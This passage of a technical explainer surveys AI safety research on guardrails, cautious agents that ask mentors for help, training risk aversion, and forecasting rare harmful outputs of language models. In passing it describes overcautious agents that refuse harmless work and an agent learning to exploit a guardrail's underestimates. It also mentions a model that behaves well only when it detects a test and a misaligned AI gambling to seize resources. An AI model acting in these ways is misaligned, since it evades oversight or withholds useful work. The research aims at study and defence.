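Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a *bandit*, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, and learns from the rewards. Each of the 10 arms had a random subset of ten possible features, and a hidden list specified which features counted toward the reward. An arm's average reward was the number of its features on the list, and individual rewards varied around that average. The agent initially gave equal weight to all 1,024 possible lists.

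If a reward exceeded a certain limit, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. Bengio and colleagues set the limit at the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous. They intended this to resemble a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasted up to 25 steps but ended early if the guardrail rejected every arm.

They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails. Two used the estimates from Propositions 3.3 and 4.5. A third used the average probability of harm over the posterior, and the fourth used the true probability, which a guardrail wouldn't normally have.

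With a small α, the Proposition 4.5 guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few deaths and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything, and the agent often died. Intermediate values did about as well as the simple average, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more. The Proposition 3.3 guardrail was about as cautious as the Proposition 4.5 guardrail with a small α, although the experiment didn't meet the proposition's conditions.

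The choice of threshold mattered even with perfect knowledge. At a threshold of 0.1, the cheating guardrail still let many agents die, because 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing an explosion have about a 93% chance of causing at least one.

Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the Proposition 4.5 estimate was at least as high as the true probability of harm. Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee would need an α below about 0.00005. For larger values, the estimate was high enough much more often than the theory guaranteed, but this was because of the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, a large α usually gave an underestimate. Engineers tuning α should therefore check it on the most dangerous actions they can simulate, not on the average one.

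The experiment couldn't test what happens when the truth is missing from the hypotheses, because every possible hidden list had a positive prior.

### Limiting overcaution

Nothing limits how far the guardrails can overestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues list this first among their open problems, because some simple hypotheses fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. One such hypothesis is that the racks in the second warehouse will collapse if a robot passes at full speed. No data from the first warehouse count against it, and with a small enough α, this hypothesis alone would keep the robot slow.

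They suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour. For example, if an operator drives the robot past the racks at full speed and the racks stay up, the collapse hypothesis loses its weight.

Most of the other open problems are computational. Computing exact posteriors is infeasible for realistic sets of hypotheses, so the guardrail would probably rely on a neural network to estimate them. The agent might then learn to find actions whose danger the network underestimates.

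The record of harm can also be wrong. The hypotheses "someone was hurt" and "the log records that someone was hurt" predict the same data until the log fails. If α is small enough, the guardrail is likely to keep considering both until then, and it can treat tampering with the log as a harm in itself.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already described an agent that learns from such a mentor. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior weight and takes them from the top until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of those models, then chooses the plan with the highest score. With the three warehouse hypotheses, a β of 0.9 would include only the empty floor, 0.99 would add the rare accident, and 0.999 would add the night crew.

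An agent this pessimistic seldom tries anything new, so it sometimes hands control to the mentor, which may be a person or a policy already known to be safe. At each step, the agent randomly picks a model of the world and a model of the mentor, in proportion to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would get. It hands over control if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case reward by a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

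Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands control to the mentor falls to zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before. This applies to any event simple enough for the agent's models to compute whether it has happened, even if the engineers never described it or thought of it.

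The proof relies on the event being absent from the data. It compares the true model of the world with a second model that is identical until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero forever. Until then, both models predict every observation equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes, and no number of runs without the event can eliminate the second model. If β is high enough to include that model, any plan that causes the event has a worst-case reward of zero, and the agent will choose another plan or hand over to the mentor.

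Let w be the prior weight of the true model and c the twin's weight divided by the true model's. The probability that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most:

(1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this below 5% requires a β above 0.9999995. Cohen and Hutter note that the mentor can make all the decisions at first, which should raise the true model's weight. If that weight rose to 0.5, a β above 0.999975 would be enough.

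The agent is cautious about good events as well as bad ones. A robot this pessimistic might refuse to carry the first shipment of a new product, or wait for an operator to do it. The proposal to raise only the probabilities of dangerous events avoids this, but someone then has to specify which events are dangerous. The theorem also stops applying to an event once it has happened, and it doesn't rule out the mentor causing that event.

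The agent can outperform its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action that earns 1 and another that earns 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time. But the guarantees assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, and the performance results hold only in the limit. The calculations are also infeasible except for very simple sets of models.

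### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studies agents that recognise unfamiliar situations and act cautiously in them. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered surface and then finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and all three possibilities fit the robot's training data, so it needs information from someone else.

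In a problem called *Heaven or Hell*, an agent must choose between two untried actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a reward of 0, and the agent cannot reverse its choice. No algorithm can guarantee a good result, because the agent can only learn which action is which by taking one.

A mentor can provide the missing information, but the agent may need to ask constantly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error. They also proved that if an agent could learn the mentor's kind of policy in an ordinary problem without catastrophes, it can also learn it when catastrophes are possible. Its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor then both fall toward zero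 as the time horizon grows.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended this from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent takes the action an ordinary learning algorithm picks if the mentor has already shown it that action in a similar situation. Otherwise it asks the mentor for help. Over a long enough period, its average reward approaches the mentor's and it asks less and less often, even though it starts with no knowledge of its environment and nobody ever resets it.

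The main assumption is *local generalization*: an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. If a person on the floor looks almost the same as a low box to the robot's sensors, the robot will treat the person as familiar and won't ask the mentor.

Learning can also be extremely slow. The limits on the agent's requests and on its total shortfall both grow with the number of steps T as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring other factors, the limit on requests in a million steps is about 32,000 if n is 1 and about 530,000 if n is 10. With 10 dimensions, the limit doesn't fall to an average of one request per ten steps until 10^22 steps have passed. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with a set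 of existing data could improve these limits considerably.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, removed the mentor. At each step, their agent either follows a policy it has already learned or does nothing. Doing nothing always earns a reward of zero, while following the policy can earn at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to be beneficial at one familiar point, and the agent can measure how far each new situation is from that point.

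The agent never acts in situations farther from the familiar one than the natural logarithm of T, or about 14 for a million steps. Within that distance, it divides the situations into small cells and acts in each cell until the evidence shows that acting there does harm. Liaw and Plaut prove that its average loss compared with the best choices falls toward zero if the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution. They also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation is too far from the familiar one. A single trial could then lose as much as a whole run could gain, while never trying could miss an equally large gain.

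This result depends on Liaw and Plaut's assumption that rewards change gradually, falling by at most L for each unit of distance. The agent can therefore make small mistakes before it can make a disastrous one. In the warehouse, an empty aisle and an aisle with someone lying in it may differ by only one unit, while the losses differ by 1,000,000. L would then have to be at least 1,000,000, and since the limit on total loss is proportional to L, that limit would be far too high to guarantee anyone's safety.

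Experiments have so far given mixed support for this approach. Plaut describes a version of CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents learned to collect it about 95% of the time, but when the researchers moved the coin, the agents ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let agents hand over control to an expert. The two rules that worked best were handing over when the agent's preferred action had a low probability and handing over at random with a fixed chance at every step. More sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than handing over at random at the start of a level.

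Handing over control at random works in CoinRun because an agent that has missed the coin can keep running around harmlessly until it asks for help. A robot that fails to notice a person on the floor may injure them before it asks.

Results for language-model agents, which act through tools such as web browsers, are more encouraging. Plaut and collaborators tested 12 models on 144 simulated tasks, with and without an instruction to quit if they could not rule out negative consequences. An AI evaluator scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. The instruction raised average safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Mentioning only that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut notes that the experiment doesn't show whether quitting itself improved safety or whether any reminder about safety would have had the same effect.

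Training can also make such agents more cautious. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that the effect of safety training largely persisted through later training for helpfulness. But across all the training methods, safer agents tended to be less helpful.

### Risk aversion learned at low stakes

Plaut acknowledges that a *misaligned* AI, one pursuing goals its developers didn't intend, would probably avoid asking for help. One proposed failsafe is to make AI systems averse to risking money, computing power and other resources. A misaligned system might then prefer a modest, reliable payment for cooperating with people to a gamble on seizing far more. Developers can't safely train it on the real gamble, so they must train it on small ones and hope the caution carries over.

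Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, created a benchmark called RiskAverseOOD to test whether it does. Developers may train a model only on gambles with prizes up to $100. The benchmark then offers it choices with astronomically large prizes, including a safe option called "Cooperate" and a riskier one that stands for rebellion. The target is an agent that values x dollars at:

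u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

This value rises toward zero as x grows but never reaches it, so even an unlimited prize is worth only slightly more than a moderate one. A guaranteed $500 has a value of about −0.007. A gamble that pays an unlimited prize with probability p, and otherwise nothing, has a value of −(1 − p), so the agent should take the $500 unless p is greater than 99.3%.

Before training, the language model Qwen3-8B chose the safe option in about 2% of the astronomical choices. The training methods raised this to very different levels:

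| Method | Safe choices at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity as it answers | 39% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Training on worked answers | 70% |
| The same, with some questions whose best options tie | 70% |

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues found similar effects in four other models. Although the training used prizes of $100 or less, the risk aversion carried over surprisingly far, at least partly holding across 98 orders of magnitude. But the researchers conclude that it isn't yet consistent enough to be a reliable failsafe. If a model chose safely 70% of the time, and its choices were independent, it would make ten safe choices in a row only about 3% of the time. The choices in the tests were also hypothetical, and a model may behave differently when real resources are at stake.

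Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, described a risk-averse character in plain language and trained models to behave as if they were always given that description. They changed the form of the test questions, for example by replacing numerical probabilities with words such as "likely", or by requiring the model to act through a tool. On four such tests, the best character-trained versions of two Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time on average, compared with 46–57% for models trained on the benchmark's own questions. On two Gemma models, the older methods did as well or better.

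Without a list of options to choose from, models trained with the older methods often bet their whole budget on the gamble. Part of what they learned seems to have been how to answer a familiar kind of question. One of the character-trained Gemma models was instead too cautious on every question that tested whether it would accept a worthwhile risk. Character training also unintentionally made all four models favor immediate rewards more.

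Some models already become more cautious as stakes rise. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026), Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave up about 5% of a gamble's expected value for certainty at the lowest stakes, and about 15% when the expected value was $10 million. Qwen3-8B stayed close to risk-neutral at all stakes. The target agent in RiskAverseOOD is far more cautious. Offered an even chance of $20 million or nothing, a model that gives up 15% would trade the gamble for at least about $8.5 million, while the target agent would trade it for as little as $70.

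However, risk aversion can't correct a learned probability of zero, because it changes the penalty an agent assigns to a bad outcome but not the outcome's estimated probability.

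## Estimating failures that tests of a language model have not shown

A developer who tests a language model can also get a zero, but as a count, such as no harmful answers in 100,000 tests. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in ten million. Then 100,000 tests have a 99% chance of producing no such answer, but a billion queries would produce about 100. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* points out that a deployed model might process billions of queries every day.

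By the rule of three, 100,000 clean tests give an upper limit of 3 in 100,000. That is 300 times the true rate, and lowering the limit to the true rate would take 30 million clean tests. Suppose a filter that stops every dangerous answer costs $50 million per billion queries, and each dangerous answer does $100,000 of damage. The filter is worth buying if it would stop more than 500 dangerous answers per billion queries. It would actually stop about 100, but a buyer relying on the upper limit would plan for as many as 30,000 and might buy it.

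To do better, the developer has to learn more from each test than whether one answer was harmful. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a query that gets a safe answer once may get a harmful one later. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. When the models always chose the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When they chose words partly at random and answered each request 10,000 times, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests, and Qwen to 64%.

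### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Most of the researchers behind *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They start from each query's *elicitation probability*, the probability p that it produces the harmful behaviour. A query with a p of 0.001 will pass most tests, but it is much closer to failure than one with a p of one in a trillion. The forecast has five steps:

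1. Estimate p for every test query.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Rank the scores. With 1,000 test queries, the highest score stands for the level that about one query in 1,000 reaches, the next for the level that two in 1,000 reach, and so on.
4. Plot the logarithm of that share against the score, and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in deployment, and convert the score there back to a probability.

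If the line is ln(share) = a × score + b, the forecast score at one query in n is −(ln n + b)/a. Suppose the line gives a score of −2 at one query in 1,000, which means the riskiest of the 1,000 test queries produced a harmful answer about 0.06% of the time. Suppose also that the score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer. At one query in 100,000 the score is then −1, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a harmful answer about 7% of the time.

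The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent values tends to follow one of three families of distribution. For one of these, the Gumbel family, the upper tail is nearly straight on this kind of plot. Jones and colleagues argue informally, without proof, that the scores should behave this way.

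They tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence for each substance. They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1.7 means a forecast was off by a factor of about 50.

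| Quantity forecast | Straight line | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set probability, when almost none in the tests exceeded it | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output in 10,000 to 500,000 queries, from 1,000 tests | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error for the highest probability fell from 2.0 with 100 test queries to 1.3 with 1,000. Overall, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 queries to forecast results for 90,000. In a smaller experiment that sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was 0.17.

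The forecasts tended to be too high. They fell below the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. When Jones and colleagues used the forecasts to choose between two models for generating test queries, they again found a slight overestimate, which grew with the length of the forecast.

The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and note that people trying to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it. Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage and updating the forecast while the model is in use.

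### When the straight line fails

Anthropic compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold it is farther down. But a lake can have a layer of much colder water that shallow measurements don't reach. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast has the same weakness and splits its error into several parts.

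Random noise usually raises the forecast. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score, but on a logarithmic scale its average rarity is about one in 1,800. The plot therefore makes the top scores look more common than they are, and the line climbs too fast.

The straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, and too low if they rise faster and faster. It can also be far too low if deployment includes a rare, risky kind of query that the tests lack, because the line then describes only the other queries.

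Schwarzer and Niekum tried the forecast on real user messages marked as toxic, from a collection called WildChat. They forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In one case it was too low by a factor of about 60, though they picked that case to illustrate a large error.

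Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance with the same instructions, so their test sets probably contained fewer surprises than real messages do. A developer can't rely on the forecast to overestimate the risk just because it did so in those tests.

If a model's scores on common queries contain little information about its scores on rare ones, a better forecasting method won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself to make the forecast more accurate. At each step, they randomly split a large collection of tasks into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for deployment. They use the test set to forecast the highest scores in the larger set, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error.

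In the main language-model experiment, the model is told never to reveal a password, and each task is an attempt to extract it. Unusually effective attempts make up 0.32% of the tasks. A test set of 44 tasks has about an 87% chance of containing none of these attempts, while a deployment set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one.

Making the model worse can make such a forecast accurate. In a run without safeguards, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would raise a task's risk score. With this restriction, training reduced the squared error about 60-fold on passwords the model had not trained on. Ordinary safety training and correcting the forecast afterward each reduced it less than sixfold.

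The advantage was smaller in other experiments. In a grid world with rare traps, the method reduced the squared error 14-fold, but training the agent to earn more reward reduced it 15-fold. On the toxic messages, the first training runs left the models unable to reply normally. A gentler version of the training reduced the squared error 3.2-fold and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of messages.

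Schwarzer and Niekum also tested a distribution shift by taking test tasks only from the mildest group and deployment tasks from the others. Before training, the shift raised the squared error from 3.08 to 13.83. Training on the same mismatch reduced the error 59-fold, nearly as much as without a shift. But such training requires samples from the deployment distribution, which developers don't have if the shift is unforeseen. It also isn't enough for the two distributions to be close. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that even a tiny KL divergence between them allows an arbitrarily large gap between their highest scores if the deployment is large enough.

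### Measuring the risk of a single query

These forecasts need a probability of harm for each query, and ordinary sampling is a slow way to get it. If the probability is 0.0001, there is a 95% chance that 500 answers will contain nothing harmful. Angell and colleagues instead use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight each answer to correct for the alteration:

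estimate = average of h × p/q

Here p is the answer's probability under the original model, q is its probability under the altered copy, and h is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10% of the copy's answers are harmful, and each of these is 1,000 times more probable under the copy than under the original. The estimate is then 0.1/1,000, or 0.0001, and 500 samples from the copy would include about 50 harmful answers.

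The estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true probability. This holds only if the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the copy gives one of them a probability of zero, that answer is never counted and the estimate is too low on average. Mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the copy's prevents this.

Angell and colleagues matched the results of ordinary sampling with a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. For the rarest outcomes, the ordinary results are themselves uncertain. For example, ten harmful answers in 10,000 are consistent with any probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and it uses a second AI model to judge which answers are harmful. If the second model fails to detect some kinds of harm, the estimate will be too low however many samples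 the developer takes.

Each estimate applies only to the exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, generally keeping the meaning. For one request, the riskiest new wording raised Phi-4's estimated probability of harm from five in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B rose from zero to 14%.

A developer therefore needs estimates for many queries. Let F be the share of queries whose probability of harm is no higher than some threshold. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds the threshold is:

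1 − F^n

If one query in 1,000 exceeds a given threshold, 5,000 new queries have about a 99% chance of including at least one that does. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests to make such forecasts for the other 70%, and the forecasts were close. But this is an easy test, because the larger set was only 2.3 times the size of the smaller one and a random split puts versions of the same request in both.

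If none of the tested queries exceeds the threshold, the observed share F is 1 and the formula gives zero again. The developer then has to extrapolate, as Jones and colleagues do.

### Estimating a failure without finding an example

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, studies failures so rare that nobody can find an input that causes them. Its formal problem, *low probability estimation*, starts with a model M, a distribution D of inputs and a yes-or-no test C of the output. The task is to estimate:

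Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], with x drawn from D

One reason to estimate failures that tests have not shown is that a model might behave well whenever it detects a test. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* suggests looking for structure inside the model instead of examples of failure. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 ways at once, and each extreme occurs in 1% of cases. If the extremes are independent, the probability of a catastrophic output is 0.01^20, or 10^(−40), which is far too small to measure by sampling.

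*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compared estimation methods on small language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a particular *token* (a word or part of a word) becoming the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each of eight distributions. They chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each method 65,536 runs of the model.

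Two of the methods applied importance sampling to inputs instead of answers. They searched for inputs that made the token more likely and weighted the results. The best method based on the model's internals split the numbers in the model's final layer into two uncorrelated parts and treated the parts as independent. It combined each run's first part with every run's second part, so 65,536 runs gave about 4.3 billion combinations. If the token requires an unusual value in both parts, and each part is unusual in one run in 1,000, the method can estimate a probability of one in a million even if no run was unusual in both.

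Importance sampling did better than the internals-based methods, and all the methods beat the best constant guess. But the importance-sampling methods often returned zero, for which the study's score was undefined, so the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula. They fitted the formula to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, so they needed no adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often returned zero. An unbiased method can do this if, for example, it returns zero in 99 of 100 runs and 100 times the true value in the other. The internals-based method overestimated, especially for the rarest tokens.

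They also added a method that estimates the rare event's probability in stages. At each stage it keeps the internal states closest to producing the token, copies them and varies the copies. If 10% of the states pass each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1^6, or one in a million. The method's estimates were less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

The ranking of the methods depended on how the score penalized errors. When it penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the older internals-based method on the two-layer model. The older method did better than the staged one when the score penalized underestimates much more, because it tended to overestimate. The original study's score gives a tenfold underestimate a penalty of about 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate a penalty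 of about 1.4.

Parulekar and Liu conclude that a method that overestimates may be preferable for cautious audits of catastrophic risk. But their score and the original one are both proper scoring rules, so deliberately overestimating does not improve the expected score under either.

All these experiments used artificial inputs whose tokens were independent. In real text, properties can occur together for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. In a post on the forum LessWrong, a former Alignment Research Center researcher imagines a model that fails only on prompts that are all three of extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind. Each property appears in 2 of 10,000 tests. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 in a trillion. If they always occur together, it is 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times as high.

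The centre holds that an estimate needs to reflect only the correlations that the model has learned. The former researcher considers this reasonable but doubts that it would produce useful estimates of how often a model will misbehave in the real world.

The centre accepts that distribution shift can make its estimates highly uninformative. Adding noise to the inputs is a partial remedy, because the distribution then covers more of what might happen. The extreme version is a uniform distribution, which includes every possible input, but a failure rate on random text is a poor guide to failures with real users. Some triggers would still be practically impossible to cover. For example, a model might behave well until its input contains the prime factors of a particular enormous number that nobody has yet factored, and any distribution the engineers built would give those factors a negligible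 probability.

Theorists have since had more success with simpler networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied basic neural networks with random weights. Their method estimates a network's average output without running it on any input. It starts with inputs that follow a bell curve and calculates how each layer changes their averages, spread and correlations. More accurate versions also track departures from the bell curve. For a network with n units per layer, the best version reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling.

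The method does even better on rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, with about as much computing as N samples take, the method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N with an error below 30%. With N equal to 100,000, that would be a probability of one in ten million, the chatbot's failure rate in the opening example.

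But a chatbot is a trained network, and training can create patterns that this method doesn't track. Hilton has described the centre's conjecture that an algorithm that uses the network's structure can estimate anything sampling can, at least as well. Showing that this is useful for trained networks is a long way off. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo*, a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters, includes one with only 432. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough to match sampling on that model or on most of the other larger ones in the collection.

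### Adding a margin on purpose

A method that happens to overestimate doesn't provide a dependable safety margin. The internals-based method's overestimates were largest for the rarest tokens, and the straight-line forecast tended to overestimate on one set of queries and underestimate on another. For this reason, Schwarzer and Niekum penalise overestimates as heavily as underestimates. They suggest making the forecast accurate first, then adding a margin or using an upper confidence limit.

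Importance sampling for a single query suits this approach best, because the developer can calculate the estimate's uncertainty from the spread of the weighted samples. If the estimate is 0.0001 with a standard error of 0.00003, the upper 95% limit is about 0.00015. But if none of the sampled answers is harmful, the estimate, its standard error and the limit are all zero, and the developer has to apply the rule of three to ordinary samples instead.

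Setting a limit for all future queries is harder. Suppose the developer knows the exact probability of harm for 100,000 test queries, and each is below one in a billion. With 95% confidence, at most about 3 in 100,000 future queries are riskier than the riskiest one tested. But those few could produce harmful answers every time, so the limit on the overall failure rate is still about 3 in 100,000, the same limit that 100,000 ordinary tests with no failures would give. A lower limit requires an assumption about the untested queries, such as the straight line.

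Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty range for their forecasts, but their past errors suggest a margin. Of the forecasts from 900 to 90,000 queries, 86% were within a factor of ten, so multiplying every forecast by ten would have left at most 14% of them too low. To reduce that to 5%, a developer could make forecasts for large sets of queries whose risks are already known, and choose a multiplier that leaves only 5% of those forecasts too low. The sets need to resemble what users will ask.

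None of these margins covers unforeseen kinds of queries. Suppose one query in 10,000 after launch is of a kind that the tests didn't include, and the chatbot answers 1% of those dangerously. That adds one dangerous answer per million queries, ten times the original rate. A billion queries would then produce about 1,100 dangerous answers instead of 100, and the filter would be worth buying.

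## Making dangerous events more frequent in training and correcting for it

Engineers can also change the training data instead of the model's output. They could put a dummy on the warehouse floor in one of every ten runs, or simulate a figure lying down. The robot would then learn what a person on the floor looks like and how early to brake, which it can't learn from a minimum probability set on the model's output.

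But the model would also learn that someone lies in the path in 10% of runs. This is 10,000 times the break-even probability, so the robot would slow down whenever it couldn't see the whole path. To get a useful probability as well as a good response, the engineers have to convert the model's output back to real frequencies.

### The curse of rarity

Developers of self-driving cars have long had too few dangerous events to learn from. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, describe the problem as a combination of very rare dangerous events and hugely varied driving situations. When a car's software learns to recognise objects, ordinary examples often outnumber safety-critical ones by more than a million to one, while the usual remedies for unbalanced data can handle ratios of up to about 1,000 to one. As cars become safer, they have even fewer dangerous events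 to learn from.

Liu and Feng also prove a theorem about how rarity slows learning. At each training step, the algorithm calculates an adjustment to the neural network from each example in a batch of data, then applies the average. Suppose the adjustments from ordinary examples average zero and are individually about as large as those from dangerous examples. Ordinary examples then add only noise. If a share p of the examples are dangerous, setting the other adjustments to zero leaves the expected average unchanged and reduces its variance by a factor of at least 1/p, or at least a million when one example in a million is dangerous.

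The researchers had already used this idea in *dense deep reinforcement learning*, which learns only from safety-critical moments. They used this method to train simulated traffic that tests a self-driving car with dangerous manoeuvres. Someone still has to define which moments are critical, and Liu and Feng say there is little theory to guide that choice.

The theorem applies to rare events but not to events that are missing from the training data. Engineers have to find examples of those elsewhere or create them. Tesla has proposed looking for unusual events by comparing what its software would have done with what the human driver did. Others simulate dangerous scenarios.

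Liu and Feng also suggest building models that reason better from little data, since people usually learn to drive in under 100 hours. They further suggest making dangerous situations less common, for example with roadside sensors that detect what a car can't. In a warehouse, a camera above each blind corner would serve the same purpose.

### Converting back to real frequencies

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A camera reading multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a person on the floor looks the same in training as in real use, and so does an empty floor. The likelihood ratio is then the same in both, and only the starting odds differ:

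model odds = training odds of the event × likelihood ratio

corrected odds = real odds of the event × likelihood ratio

Dividing the second line by the first removes the likelihood ratio:

corrected odds = model odds × (real odds of the event / training odds of the event)

If someone lies in the path in one training run in ten, the training odds are 1/9. If the real rate is 0.0001, the real odds are 1/9,999. Correcting the model's output then means multiplying its odds by about 0.0009. When the model gives a probability of 50%, its odds are 1, and the corrected probability is about 0.0009. That is still 90 times the break-even probability, so the robot should slow down.

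The real rate is unknown when the event has never occurred. Entering the observed rate of zero makes the corrected probability zero whatever the camera shows, which brings back the original problem. The engineers have to supply an assumed minimum, such as the 0.0001 from the rule of three, and the result depends heavily on it:

| Assumed real rate | Model gives 10% | Model gives 50% | Model gives 99% |
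|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 | 0.08 |
| 0.000033 | 0.000033 | 0.0003 | 0.03 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000009 | 0.0009 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the assumed rate is one in a million, the robot would go at full speed when the model outputs 50%, but would still slow down at 99%. The assumed rate therefore matters most when the view is unclear.

Political scientists have used this kind of correction for decades. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, had 303,814 yearly records of pairs of countries, only 1,042 of them for pairs at war. They recommend collecting every war but only a small random sample of the peaceful pairs, then correcting the estimates for the uneven sampling. This can save up to 99% of the variable cost of data collection.

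Their model, logistic regression, predicts the logarithm of the odds. *Rare Events*, a set of statistics notes, describes their correction as subtracting a constant from every prediction, which is the odds formula written in logarithms. For the robot, the constant is about 7. Users of Zelig, a statistics package that includes their method, can enter the true rate or a lower and upper bound on it. If they enter neither, Zelig doesn't correct for the sampling.

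Engineers can also make the correction during training with *importance weighting*, which gives each example a weight equal to its real frequency divided by its training frequency. If 3,000 of 30,000 training runs include a dummy and the assumed real rate is 0.0001, each run with a dummy gets a weight of 0.001 and each ordinary run gets about 1.1. The 3,000 runs with a dummy then count as only three. The model still benefits from 3,000 different views of a person on the floor, but each one has little influence on what it learns.

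### What happens without a correction

Medical researchers have measured the effect of leaving the correction out. They often balance their data before training, so that patients with and without a disease are equally common. Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, compared three ways of doing this with leaving the data alone:

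- discarding patients without the disease;
- duplicating patients with it;
- adding synthetic patients by SMOTE, a method that interpolates between real cases.

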